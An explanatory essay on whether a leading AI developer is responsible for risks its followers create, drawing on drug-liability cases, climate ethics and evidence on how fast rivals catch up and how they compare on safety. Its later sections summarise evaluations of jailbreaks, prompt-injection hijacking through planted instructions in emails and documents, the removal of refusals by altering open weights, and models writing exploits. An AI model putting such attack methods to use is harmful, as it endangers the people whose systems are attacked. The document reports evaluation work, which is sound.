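People argued about pioneers and their imitators long before there were AI companies. In many markets, imitators eventually take most of the business. Some American courts have held the original maker of a drug liable for injuries caused by a rival's copy. Governments have argued for decades over what countries that industrialised early owe to those that followed.

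### Who profits from going first

One common idea of fairness is that whoever gains from a risky activity should bear the losses it causes. If the first developer to reach the frontier earns the most, this is a reason to hold it more responsible than its followers.

A first-mover advantage is a benefit a company gets from entering a market before its rivals. *Entry Timing Advantages*, a review of research, describes the most widely accepted list of its sources, which David Montgomery and Marvin Lieberman drew up in 1988. A pioneer may stay ahead in technology, secure scarce assets before anyone else wants them, or win customers who then find it costly or risky to switch. An AI company might do all three by using its best model in its own research, signing long contracts for chips, and selling to businesses that build their software around its product.

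Latecomers have advantages too. The first one listed in *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) is free-riding, which means benefiting from investments the pioneer paid for. A latecomer also faces less uncertainty about what works and what people will buy. It may be able to use a newer technology, while the pioneer is slow to change.

Studies in the 1970s and 1980s suggested that pioneers usually did well. In one widely used database, they had an average market share of 29%, and almost half were market leaders. But the database left out failed companies. It also relied on managers to say whether their own business had been a pioneer, and managers described as many as 52% of the businesses that way.

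Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used old magazines and books instead, preferring accounts written while each market was new. They defined the pioneer as the first company to sell a product of a new kind, whether or not it survived. Of the 50 kinds of product they studied, 14 were too old for them to identify a pioneer. The other 36 came from three samples:

- 17 fairly recent consumer products, such as microwave ovens and light beer
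- 12 products from a magazine's list of brands that had led in 1923 and mostly still led in 1983
- 7 products with famous pioneers, such as copiers and instant cameras

The first sample surprised Golder and Tellis, so they added a second and third that were more likely to make pioneers look successful. They also looked at early leaders, the companies with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

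| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after in markets that began after the Second World War. Chux, for example, sold disposable nappies in 1950, and Pampers arrived in 1961 and took over the market. Golder and Tellis attribute the early leaders' success to their willingness to spend heavily once they saw an opportunity.

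The figures measure market share, not profit, so some pioneers that failed may have earned plenty before competitors arrived. The results also depend on how each market is defined. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a latecomer because 3M was selling a copying machine nine years earlier, but someone who considered Xerox's machine a new kind of product would call it the pioneer. People could similarly disagree about which AI company was first.

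Pioneers seem to do especially badly where technology keeps improving. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which also covers 36 kinds of product, finds that pioneers have smaller market shares and fail more often when later entrants can use much better technology. AI looks like such a market, although its followers arrive within months rather than 13 years.

If responsibility followed companies' actual profits, it would often fall on a successful imitator. That may seem right for company B, which skips the checks and could use the savings to undercut company A. But the rule would also excuse a company that released a dangerous system and went bankrupt, while holding a careful rival responsible because it happened to prosper.

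The profit a company hoped for is a better guide to blame than the profit it made. Golder and Tellis suggest that companies rush to be first because even a small chance of dominating a market can be very valuable. A company that endangers other people for such a chance is no less to blame if a competitor ends up with the money. Actual profits are more relevant to deciding who can afford to pay for precautions or compensation.

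### When the law makes a rival copy the label

Manufacturers don't normally have to warn people about another company's product. The usual reason, given in the California Supreme Court's *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017), is that a manufacturer has no control over the design, safety or warnings of a rival's product. A few American courts have made an exception for prescription drugs, called innovator liability, which allows a patient who took a generic copy to sue the company that makes the original, brand-name drug.

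The exception exists because of how American law treats drug labels:

1. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that it is safe and effective, and write a label with adequate warnings.
2. Since 1984, other companies have been able to sell generic copies without repeating the trials, but they have to use the same label.
3. If new evidence of danger appears, the brand-name maker can strengthen the warning at once, without waiting for the regulator's approval. A generic maker can change its label only to match.

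In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pliva v. Mensing* (2011), patients said that the labels on a generic stomach drug had not warned them properly. The court ruled five to four that federal law blocked such claims, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court holds federal law preempts in generic drug cases* (2011). State law required a safer label, but the generic makers could not provide one without federal permission. Two years earlier, the court had allowed patients to sue brand-name makers over inadequate warnings. Generics have about 90% of the market, according to Insurance Journal (2018), so most patients harmed by a bad label could not sue the company that had made their pills.

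In *Conte v. Wyeth, Inc* (2008), the California Court of Appeal had already let one such patient sue the company that sold the brand-name drug, which she had never taken. Elizabeth Conte developed an incurable neurological disorder after taking generic metoclopramide for almost four years, although the regulator had approved it for only 12 weeks of use. The court reasoned that Wyeth, the brand-name seller, could foresee that doctors would rely on its information and that pharmacists would then hand out the generic.

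Wyeth's side objected that generic makers already benefit from the pioneer's work, so making the pioneer pay for them as well would be unfair. The judges answered that a pioneer gets patent protection for a time and can charge more even after the patent expires. They also saw nothing unfair in making a company pay its share for injuries that its own false information helped cause.

The state's highest court agreed in *T.H.* A pregnant woman had taken generic terbutaline in 2007 to delay labour, and doctors later diagnosed her twins with autism. The family said that Novartis, which used to make the brand-name version, should have warned of evidence that the drug could harm a fetus's brain. The court decided only whether Novartis could owe the twins a duty, not whether the drug had caused their autism. It held that a brand-name maker owes a duty to people who take the generic, because the maker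 "knows to a legal certainty" that the generic's label will repeat any fault in its own.

The California Supreme Court also considered incentives. Once generics arrive, the original maker loses most of its sales, and with them much of its reason to keep the label up to date. Making it liable to the generics' customers restores that reason, and costs a careful company nothing extra, since it has to maintain the label anyway.

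Novartis had sold its rights to the drug six years before the mother took it. According to *California Supreme Court Recognizes "Innovator Liability"*, by the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, the judges were unanimous about the duty to users of the generic version but split four to three on whether it could continue after the sale. The majority said a company can't excuse its own negligence by arguing that someone else should have corrected the mistake.

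Most courts, however, have rejected innovator liability. *Why Courts Should Continue to Reject Innovator Liability Theories* (Behrens and Appel, 2024) cites more than 150 such decisions. Alabama's highest court accepted the theory in 2014, and the state's legislature overturned the ruling within a year. Massachusetts took a middle position in 2018, allowing claims only if the brand-name maker recklessly disregarded an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.

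The leading refusal to hold a brand-name maker liable is *Foster v. American Home Products* (1994), about a six-week-old girl who died after taking a generic antihistamine. A federal appeals court said it would be especially unfair to blame the brand-name maker for a product whose manufacture it did not control. The California judges replied that *Foster* mistakenly assumed generic makers could strengthen their own warnings. They also noted that many of the other refusals came from federal courts, which are cautious about extending state law.

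Some refusals don't depend on that mistake. In 2014 another federal appeals court ruled against patients from 22 states, saying that such injuries result from laws that brand-name makers don't control. The same year, Iowa's highest court refused to turn brand-name makers into insurers for their competitors. It asked whether the leading maker of car seats would also have to pay when a child was hurt in a rival's seat that copied its design.

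The car seat is a much closer match for A and B than the drug label is. The rival is free to test and improve the design, just as B is free to vet its customers as A does. Even the California judges based the duty on the original maker's control of the label, so their reasoning would not make A liable for B's system merely because A had shown that such a system could be built.

A might be liable for harm caused by B if A controlled B's safeguards. Suppose a regulator required every developer to use A's test for dangerous abilities, and A knew that the test missed some of them. A would be in much the same position as Novartis. A might also be liable if it had vouched for a bad test that others chose to adopt. The *T.H.* opinion cites a 1969 case in which a woman hurt by defective shoes could sue *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which had given them its seal of approval. On this reasoning, a leader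 is responsible for what it tells others about safety, but not merely for setting an example that they follow.

A more recent decision shows that foreseeable harm isn't always enough to create a duty of care, even in California. In August 2026 the state's highest court ruled 6–1 that a drug maker owes no such duty when it decides whether and when to develop a possibly safer alternative to a drug that isn't defective (Faegre Drinker's *California Supreme Court Rejects Duty to Innovate* (2026)). Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers* notes that the alternative had not yet completed large trials, and that much of the court's reasoning depended on this. The case was about a company that allegedly moved too slowly, so it doesn't settle whether an AI company could be liable for moving too fast.

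### Early emitters and late emitters

Britain, Germany and the United States burned coal for generations before scientists agreed that carbon dioxide was dangerously warming the planet. China and India emitted most of their carbon dioxide later, when the danger was well known. Under the United Nations climate treaty of 1992, countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", and developed countries are supposed to take the lead. Philosophers disagree about whether the early emissions justify asking more of developed countries.

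In *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999), Henry Shue argued that industrial countries gained an unfair advantage by imposing the damage from their growth on others without consent, so they should now carry an extra burden at least as large as that advantage. He considered the objection that these countries didn't know about the damage, and replied that it confuses punishment with responsibility. He thought it would be unfair to punish people for effects they could not have foreseen, but noted that we often expect people to put right harm they did by accident. He added that industrial countries kept emitting long after they could no longer claim ignorance.

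Simon Caney objected in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005) that it could be unfair to make people pay for harm they had no way of knowing about, even if nobody calls the payment a punishment. He would charge countries for exceeding their fair share of emissions from about 1990, the year of the first major United Nations scientific report on climate change. Those who are best off today would pay for earlier, innocent emissions, because they can most easily afford to.

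The difference can be large. Suppose an early emitter released 100 units of carbon dioxide before anyone knew of the danger and 20 afterwards, while a late emitter released 80 units, all of them afterwards. The early emitter is responsible for 60% of the total (120 of 200 units) if all emissions count, but 20% (20 of 100 units) if only the later ones do. It may still pay most of the costs under Caney's approach, since countries that industrialised early tend to be rich.

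A leading AI company can't plead ignorance to the same extent. A nineteenth-century mill owner had no reason to think that coal smoke would change the climate, whereas many AI developers were warning of catastrophe before they built their most capable systems. A and B are also only six months apart, so the people who made the decisions can still be held responsible for them. A knew of the danger once it had tested its system, so Caney's argument might excuse the original training run but very little after it.

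Shue's argument carries over better in one respect. It can justify making A responsible for reducing a danger that A helped to create, without showing that A was to blame. But his complaint about unfair advantage belongs to the people whom AI puts at risk, not to B, because A's progress made B's work easier. Early emitters, by contrast, left latecomers worse off by using up much of the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb carbon dioxide safely.

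B also lacks the best excuse late emitters have. Many of them are poor countries that need energy to lift people out of poverty, and Shue thought everyone was entitled to enough for a decent life before having to make sacrifices for the climate. A company that wants a share of the AI market has no comparable need. Also, unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, AI systems do not all do equal damage. In the earlier arithmetic, B's careless system added three times as much risk each year as A's, so simply counting systems would understate B's contribution.

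### Sharing a bill that one company can't pay

An AI catastrophe could cost far more than the company responsible for it owns. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to guard against damage beyond that amount, and victims go uncompensated for the excess.

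Friedman proposes that the other frontier AI companies should pay the rest, an arrangement called shared residual liability. It would work like the American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

Suppose a catastrophe at B costs $1 trillion and B can pay $100 billion. If the formula assigns A half of the remaining risk, company C 30% and company D 20%, then A pays $450 billion, C $270 billion and D $180 billion. A pays more than B, even though the catastrophe happened at B.

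Leaders would probably pay more than most other companies under such a formula, because staying at the frontier takes enormous computing power. But the formula would charge them for their size, so a giant company that had never led would owe more than a small one that had led. The formula also doesn't measure how much a company speeds up its rivals.

The scheme could still discourage a leader from doing so. If A's progress makes the catastrophe at B 3 percentage points more likely, A's expected bill rises by 3% of $450 billion, or $13.5 billion. B's rises by only $3 billion, so A has more to lose from B's carelessness than B does. If each company paid only for its own accidents, A's bill would not rise.

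Friedman wants companies to have this kind of stake in one another's conduct. They might then share safety methods, agree to outside audits, or set up a joint insurance fund that charges safer members less, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests explicitly exempting such agreements from competition law, in case courts treat them as collusion.

Critics could object, as Iowa's judges did about drugs, that this turns careful companies into insurers for their competitors. A doesn't control B, and B might refuse to let A inspect anything. The objection would be weaker if a company could reduce its share of the bill by being careful. Friedman intends the formula to reward safety, but none of the three measures he suggests does so directly, so A could double its spending on safeguards and still owe the same amount.

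Friedman discusses moral hazard, the danger that companies will take more risks if others cover part of the cost. The simplest remedy is to make the responsible company pay all it can before the others pay anything. But bankrupting it could interrupt important safety work or let less scrupulous buyers acquire its staff and technology. He therefore also considers having the others contribute earlier, perhaps through loans that the responsible company must repay.

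Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* also treats membership as a design question. If the law could not reach foreign developers, they could compete without paying into the scheme, while their rivals had to pay.

As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme also depends on ordinary liability law, because the other companies owe nothing until a court holds one company liable. If one of B's customers attacked a hospital, a court might decide that the customer's free choice ended B's responsibility, in which case neither B nor A would pay anything.

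## How far followers depend on the leader: the industry record

A court or regulator that wanted to hold company A responsible for speeding up company B would have to know how much time A saved B. In the earlier arithmetic, that number alone could determine which company had the larger share of the risk. Researchers have often measured how far AI companies trail the leader, but there is much less evidence of when they would have reached the same point without it.

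### How a leader speeds up its rivals

Followers can use a leader's published methods, download its model if the weights are open, or distil it by training their own model on its answers. A leader that allows none of this can still speed up its rivals in four ways.

The leader's success proves that something is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one company's breakthrough convinces others that they can do the same, so they work hard to repeat it. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public.

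A leader's success also shows followers which approach works. AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, and many experiments fail. A company that knows which idea worked for a rival can skip testing some of the others.

A leader's success also attracts money and talent, some of which goes to competitors. Finally, a leader's product puts pressure on rivals to release their own. This pressure can change when a rival releases a system it has already built, without speeding up the rival's research, so it adds mainly to the risk of misuse.

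News of a breakthrough is much less useful to a company that lacks computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI notes that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. A leader therefore probably speeds up most the rivals that can afford to act on what they learn.

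### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Dario Amodei later said that an early release could have pushed other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks. NDTV, which reported his remarks, added that Anthropic lost its lead in the market because of the decision. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

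People disagree about whether Claude prompted OpenAI to release ChatGPT. Some have long suspected that OpenAI's staff heard about Claude or saw a demonstration of it, while others stress that the release was OpenAI's own decision. The most detailed account is a June 2026 Reuters investigation, published by Daily Sabah. Four people familiar with the events said that rumours of Anthropic's project reached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in mid-November 2022. He told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out about two weeks later.

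OpenAI already had similar projects, and its managers had once considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. If they would otherwise have kept to that date, the rumours brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months. Even this much evidence of a rival's earlier plan is rare, but the sources are anonymous, March was only one possibility, and another competitor might have made OpenAI hurry anyway.

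The rumours probably did little to speed up OpenAI's research. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, 218 days before its release. OpenAI didn't need Anthropic to show it how to build a capable chatbot. If the Reuters account is right, Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI to release a product even though Anthropic had deliberately released nothing itself.

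ChatGPT then had a much more visible effect on other developers. It attracted millions of users, and large technology companies changed their plans. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes it as a shock to Chinese developers, who scrambled to build and release their own models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have influenced each other, each sometimes leading and sometimes following. According to the Reuters investigation, Amodei moved researchers to a new kind of model around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with it. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to its coding product, Claude Code, and OpenAI has since put more resources into its own, Codex.

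### From o1 to R1

The models that Amodei wanted to match were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, in January 2025, about four months later.

Cloutier and colleagues compared R1 with o1 on a set of tests in which the best model of the period scored 100, and found R1 12.1 points behind. At the start of the previous period, the best open model had been 35.8 points behind its closed rival. An updated R1 closed the remaining gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview appeared.

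Several other companies released reasoning models within months of o1, some using much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much as training o1, though its figure for o1 is largely guesswork. The timing suggests that competitors learned from o1 where to put their effort, and Amodei's decision is more direct evidence of this.

But other companies were also working on OpenAI's idea. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major AI company was publishing research on giving models more computing power while they answer. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek had already described GRPO, the training method it later used for R1.

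The dates also make it unlikely that DeepSeek started from nothing in September. If training took three months, as in Epoch AI's example, DeepSeek would have had about a month to work out the method. It seems more likely that it had already done much of the work, and that o1 gave it more confidence to finish. In that case, o1 brought R1 forward by less than one might guess from how closely R1 followed it. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether R1 came out a few weeks sooner because of o1 or a year sooner.

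### Who caught up with Mythos

In late March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior government officials that an unreleased model called Mythos would make large cyberattacks more likely. A draft announcement called it "far ahead of any other AI model" in this area, but also predicted a wave of similar models. On 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

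The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out attacks on vulnerable networks that would take human professionals days. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview's restricted release. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks on a company, and it did slightly better than Mythos Preview on separate expert-level tasks, according to The Decoder.

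Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why the two models then seemed closer than they were. Some tests had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others were too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and compared each model's score with a straight-line trend that began in early 2025. In June it estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

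OpenAI came much closer with its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 22 July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described both Sol and Mythos as very large leaps above the earlier trend, and both could reliably take over a simulated company network. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, still judged Sol "short of Mythos" overall. So OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on some tests within weeks, and had a broadly similar ability to attack networks within about three and a half months.

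Chinese developers took longer. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the American government's AI testing centre, tested whether Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could exploit 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the leading models did in about 20 cases on average, but it completed the simulated attack on a company in one of ten attempts.

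In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 by 84.5% to 83.8% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. But eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test used earlier on Kimi K3, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. The ExploitBench result is more informative because Epoch AI had already concluded that the best models were close to the maximum score on CyberGym.

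Mythos Preview may never have had a large lead in finding software flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Which company led, and how quickly others caught up, depends on whether the dangerous step is finding a flaw or exploiting it.

Epoch AI's seven-month estimate compares Mythos Preview with the earlier trend, not with any rival. If progress had continued at its earlier rate, some company would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. OpenAI came close by July, so someone could argue that Mythos sped OpenAI up by about four months.

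The evidence for that is weak. GPT-5.5 was already ahead of the trend in April, and OpenAI must have done most of the work on it before anyone outside Anthropic had access to Mythos Preview. UK AISI also sees such hacking abilities as a by-product of general improvements in models' ability to program and work independently. Both companies were pursuing those improvements anyway. News of Mythos might have led OpenAI to put more effort into hacking or release sooner, but nothing published so far shows that it did.

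### How long followers take

Followers used to take longer to catch up. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta offered researchers the weights of a comparable model two years later. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022) concluded that a shortage of computing power had held followers back most, followed by a shortage of expertise.

Most current estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For its general index of ability, Epoch AI did this for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

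1. It found the best open-weight model available that day.
2. It looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been clearly better.
3. It counted the days since then.

For example, if the best open model on 1 May was about as good as a closed model that had led until 1 January, the lag that day was four months. The average lag over the whole period was also four months. It rises to six months if the open model has to score higher than the closed one, rather than close enough that the difference could be chance.

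In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI used a simpler method to measure the lag in hacking ability. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks and looked for an older closed model whose results were similar to the open model's. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched one that was almost seven months older.

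Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for hacking, from October. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models with American ones. Cloutier and colleagues instead measured how long an open model took to overtake particular closed models on tests of coding, research and office work.

| Follower and leader | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open and closed models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
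| Best open and closed models, July 2026 (UK AISI) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and the best closed models, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 (Cloutier and colleagues) | Coding, research and office work | 4.8 months |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | General ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

These studies disagree about whether followers are catching up. UK AISI now estimates a smaller gap in hacking than the 6 to 10 months it estimated for most of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues think the time needed to catch up has halved with each generation of models. But Epoch AI's average gap in general ability rose slightly, from three months in the period before October 2025 to four months in 2026.

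The true gaps may be larger. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out models that leading companies have not released.

Like open-weight developers, companies that mostly keep their weights private can be followers. The lead among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for example, can change within weeks. A company trailing by a few weeks may have the same ability as the leader for nearly all the time that matters.

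### Copying or independent discovery

A short lag can mean that the follower copied quickly, or that it was about to make the same discovery anyway. For example, John Landy ran a four-minute mile about six weeks after Roger Bannister ran the first in 1954. Bannister's example may have inspired him, but Landy had been within about two seconds of four minutes since 1952, so he may have been about to do it anyway.

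Sometimes the lag is too short for copying. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Fast Company Middle East called GLM-5 "Opus-like" and noted that nobody had suggested it borrowed from Opus. A week isn't long enough to design and train such a model, so the new Opus could have affected little more than GLM-5's release date. Despite the close release dates, GLM-5 scored almost nine points lower than Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index, about the average gap between open and closed models.

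A lag of six months is harder to interpret. It leaves time to notice a rival's result, change plans and train a model, but a company could also take six months to finish a project it had started long before. Better evidence would have to come from inside the follower:

- Plans and budgets from before the leader's announcement would show when the follower expected to finish. OpenAI's possible launch in March 2023 is evidence of this kind.
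- Sudden moves of staff or computing power afterwards would suggest that the leader's result mattered, as with Amodei's shift to reasoning models. They would not show how long the company would have taken otherwise.
- Records of experiments could show whether the follower had already found the method, or had been trying something else and dropped it when the news arrived.
- Unusual errors or habits shared with the leader's model could point to distillation.

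The last kind of evidence can mislead. Kimi K3 did poorly at writing exploits, and The Decoder suggests that distillation might help explain why, but Moonshot might also have put less effort into hacking ability.

Researchers could also compare how long rivals took to match advances that companies announced with how long they took to match ones kept secret. The larger the head start rivals seemed to get from an announcement, the more the news itself would seem to matter. The comparison would work only if the secrets stayed secret, and it could mislead if companies hide the advances that are hardest to copy. Mythos is not a good test, because Anthropic restricted the model but publicly described what it could do.

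Without such records, the size of the acceleration effect is a matter of judgement. The three cases make it hard to believe that the effect is zero, since OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have changed their plans in response to each other. But the cases also give little support to the idea that well-funded followers would have been years behind without the leader. A few months seems a reasonable guess for these companies, though it could be much longer for an advance that nobody else was working on.

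### Early warning

A leader's result can also make people safer by showing them what is coming. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued that as training becomes more efficient, more developers can reach a given level of ability, but the biggest spenders will usually reach it first. The biggest spenders can therefore discover a dangerous ability before it spreads and help others prepare.

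Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar argument in 2025. She called the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and argued that society should use it to strengthen its defences because governments are unlikely to stop such abilities from spreading for long. UK AISI likewise describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

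Mythos is an example of how this can work. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to act because other companies would soon have similar models. Meanwhile, organisations with early access used Mythos Preview to check their own software. Recording a flaw is the first step towards repairing it, and Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May.

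Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos, and Epoch AI cautions that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for the search. If so, the benefit came less from the new model than from the money and attention that its announcement brought. Anthropic might have achieved some of that benefit without building Mythos, by funding searches with an older model, though a warning about a hypothetical model would probably have persuaded fewer people.

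Defenders also need time to install fixes, and publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

Whether a warning makes up for acceleration depends on how long followers would otherwise have taken. In the original example, A's result in January gives hospitals and power companies six months to prepare for B's unguarded system in July. If B would have finished in September without A's result, and nobody would have seen it coming, the hospitals and power companies lose two months but gain a clear warning, which could easily be worth it. If B would have needed three years from January, they get six months' notice but lose two and a half years in which they might have replaced the vulnerable software.

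If the leader keeps its result secret, the public gets no warning, but rivals may still hear about it. If the Reuters account of 2022 is right, OpenAI learned enough about Claude to hurry its own chatbot, while most people had no idea that either company was about to release one.

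## How leaders and followers behave on safety

In the earlier arithmetic, company A had the larger share of the risk under every rule when company B took as much care as A. Critics of followers therefore need evidence that real followers take less care than leaders. That evidence is fairly strong on preventing misuse but weak on keeping control of their own systems, where the most serious known failures happened at leading companies.

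### Grades from outside experts

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence about nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a questionnaire that five companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas.

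Seven experts then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in the areas they knew best. A company's grade in each area is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six area grades. The table shows three of the six areas.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade in December 2025 | Current harms | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
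| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F | F |

The three companies that have recently taken turns at the frontier average 2.32 points, compared with 0.75 for the other six. Nationality doesn't explain the gap, since the three failing companies are American, Chinese and French. The previous index (Future of Life Institute, 2025), announced in December, found a similar divide.

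A leader can take more care than its followers and still not take enough. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The experts found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the top three companies. Those three did better than the rest mainly because they had published more research and supported outside researchers.

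The index measures how open companies are as well as how careful they are. The institute had to assume that official reports were true, and it acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. It couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire. Another records whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe, which reflects its politics more than its engineering.

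The "current harms" grades depend least on what companies publish, because they draw on outside safety tests and records of real harm. On these grades, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Part of the large overall gap between these companies therefore comes from documents the Chinese companies have not published, such as safety frameworks and whistleblower protection policies. Chinese companies also work under binding national rules, and the institute gave the experts a guide to those rules so that they would not judge the companies only by American and European practices.

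The grades also describe companies at one moment. Google took the overall lead in October. Its June grades had been lower than Anthropic's in five of the six areas and equal in the other, so at least on that evidence, the lead had passed to a company with a weaker safety record.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested some of the same companies' models directly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared an open-weight Chinese model with American models that had their normal public safeguards switched on. The results were mixed:

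- **Openly malicious requests.** CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly harmful purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.
- **Attack work with no stated bad purpose.** On ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 never refused.
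- **Biology.** GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models.
- **Hijacking.** CAISI planted hostile instructions in emails, calendars and documents that the model had to work with. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. With attacks developed specially for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.

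CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so the tests didn't include any extra filters Z.ai applies to its service. The tests are therefore a poor measure of the safeguards on Z.ai's service, but they realistically show what an attacker could do with the model. An attacker can also alter the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse, so it is at least as easy to misuse as the tests suggest.

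In later tests, UK AISI / CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its testers' work on recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". The report explains that a developer can monitor users, filter their requests or ban them only if it controls access to the model, which it no longer does once it publishes the weights.

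American officials have a stake in such comparisons. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, published a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". But CAISI's reports include some results that favour Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The British testers also found weaknesses similar to those CAISI reported.

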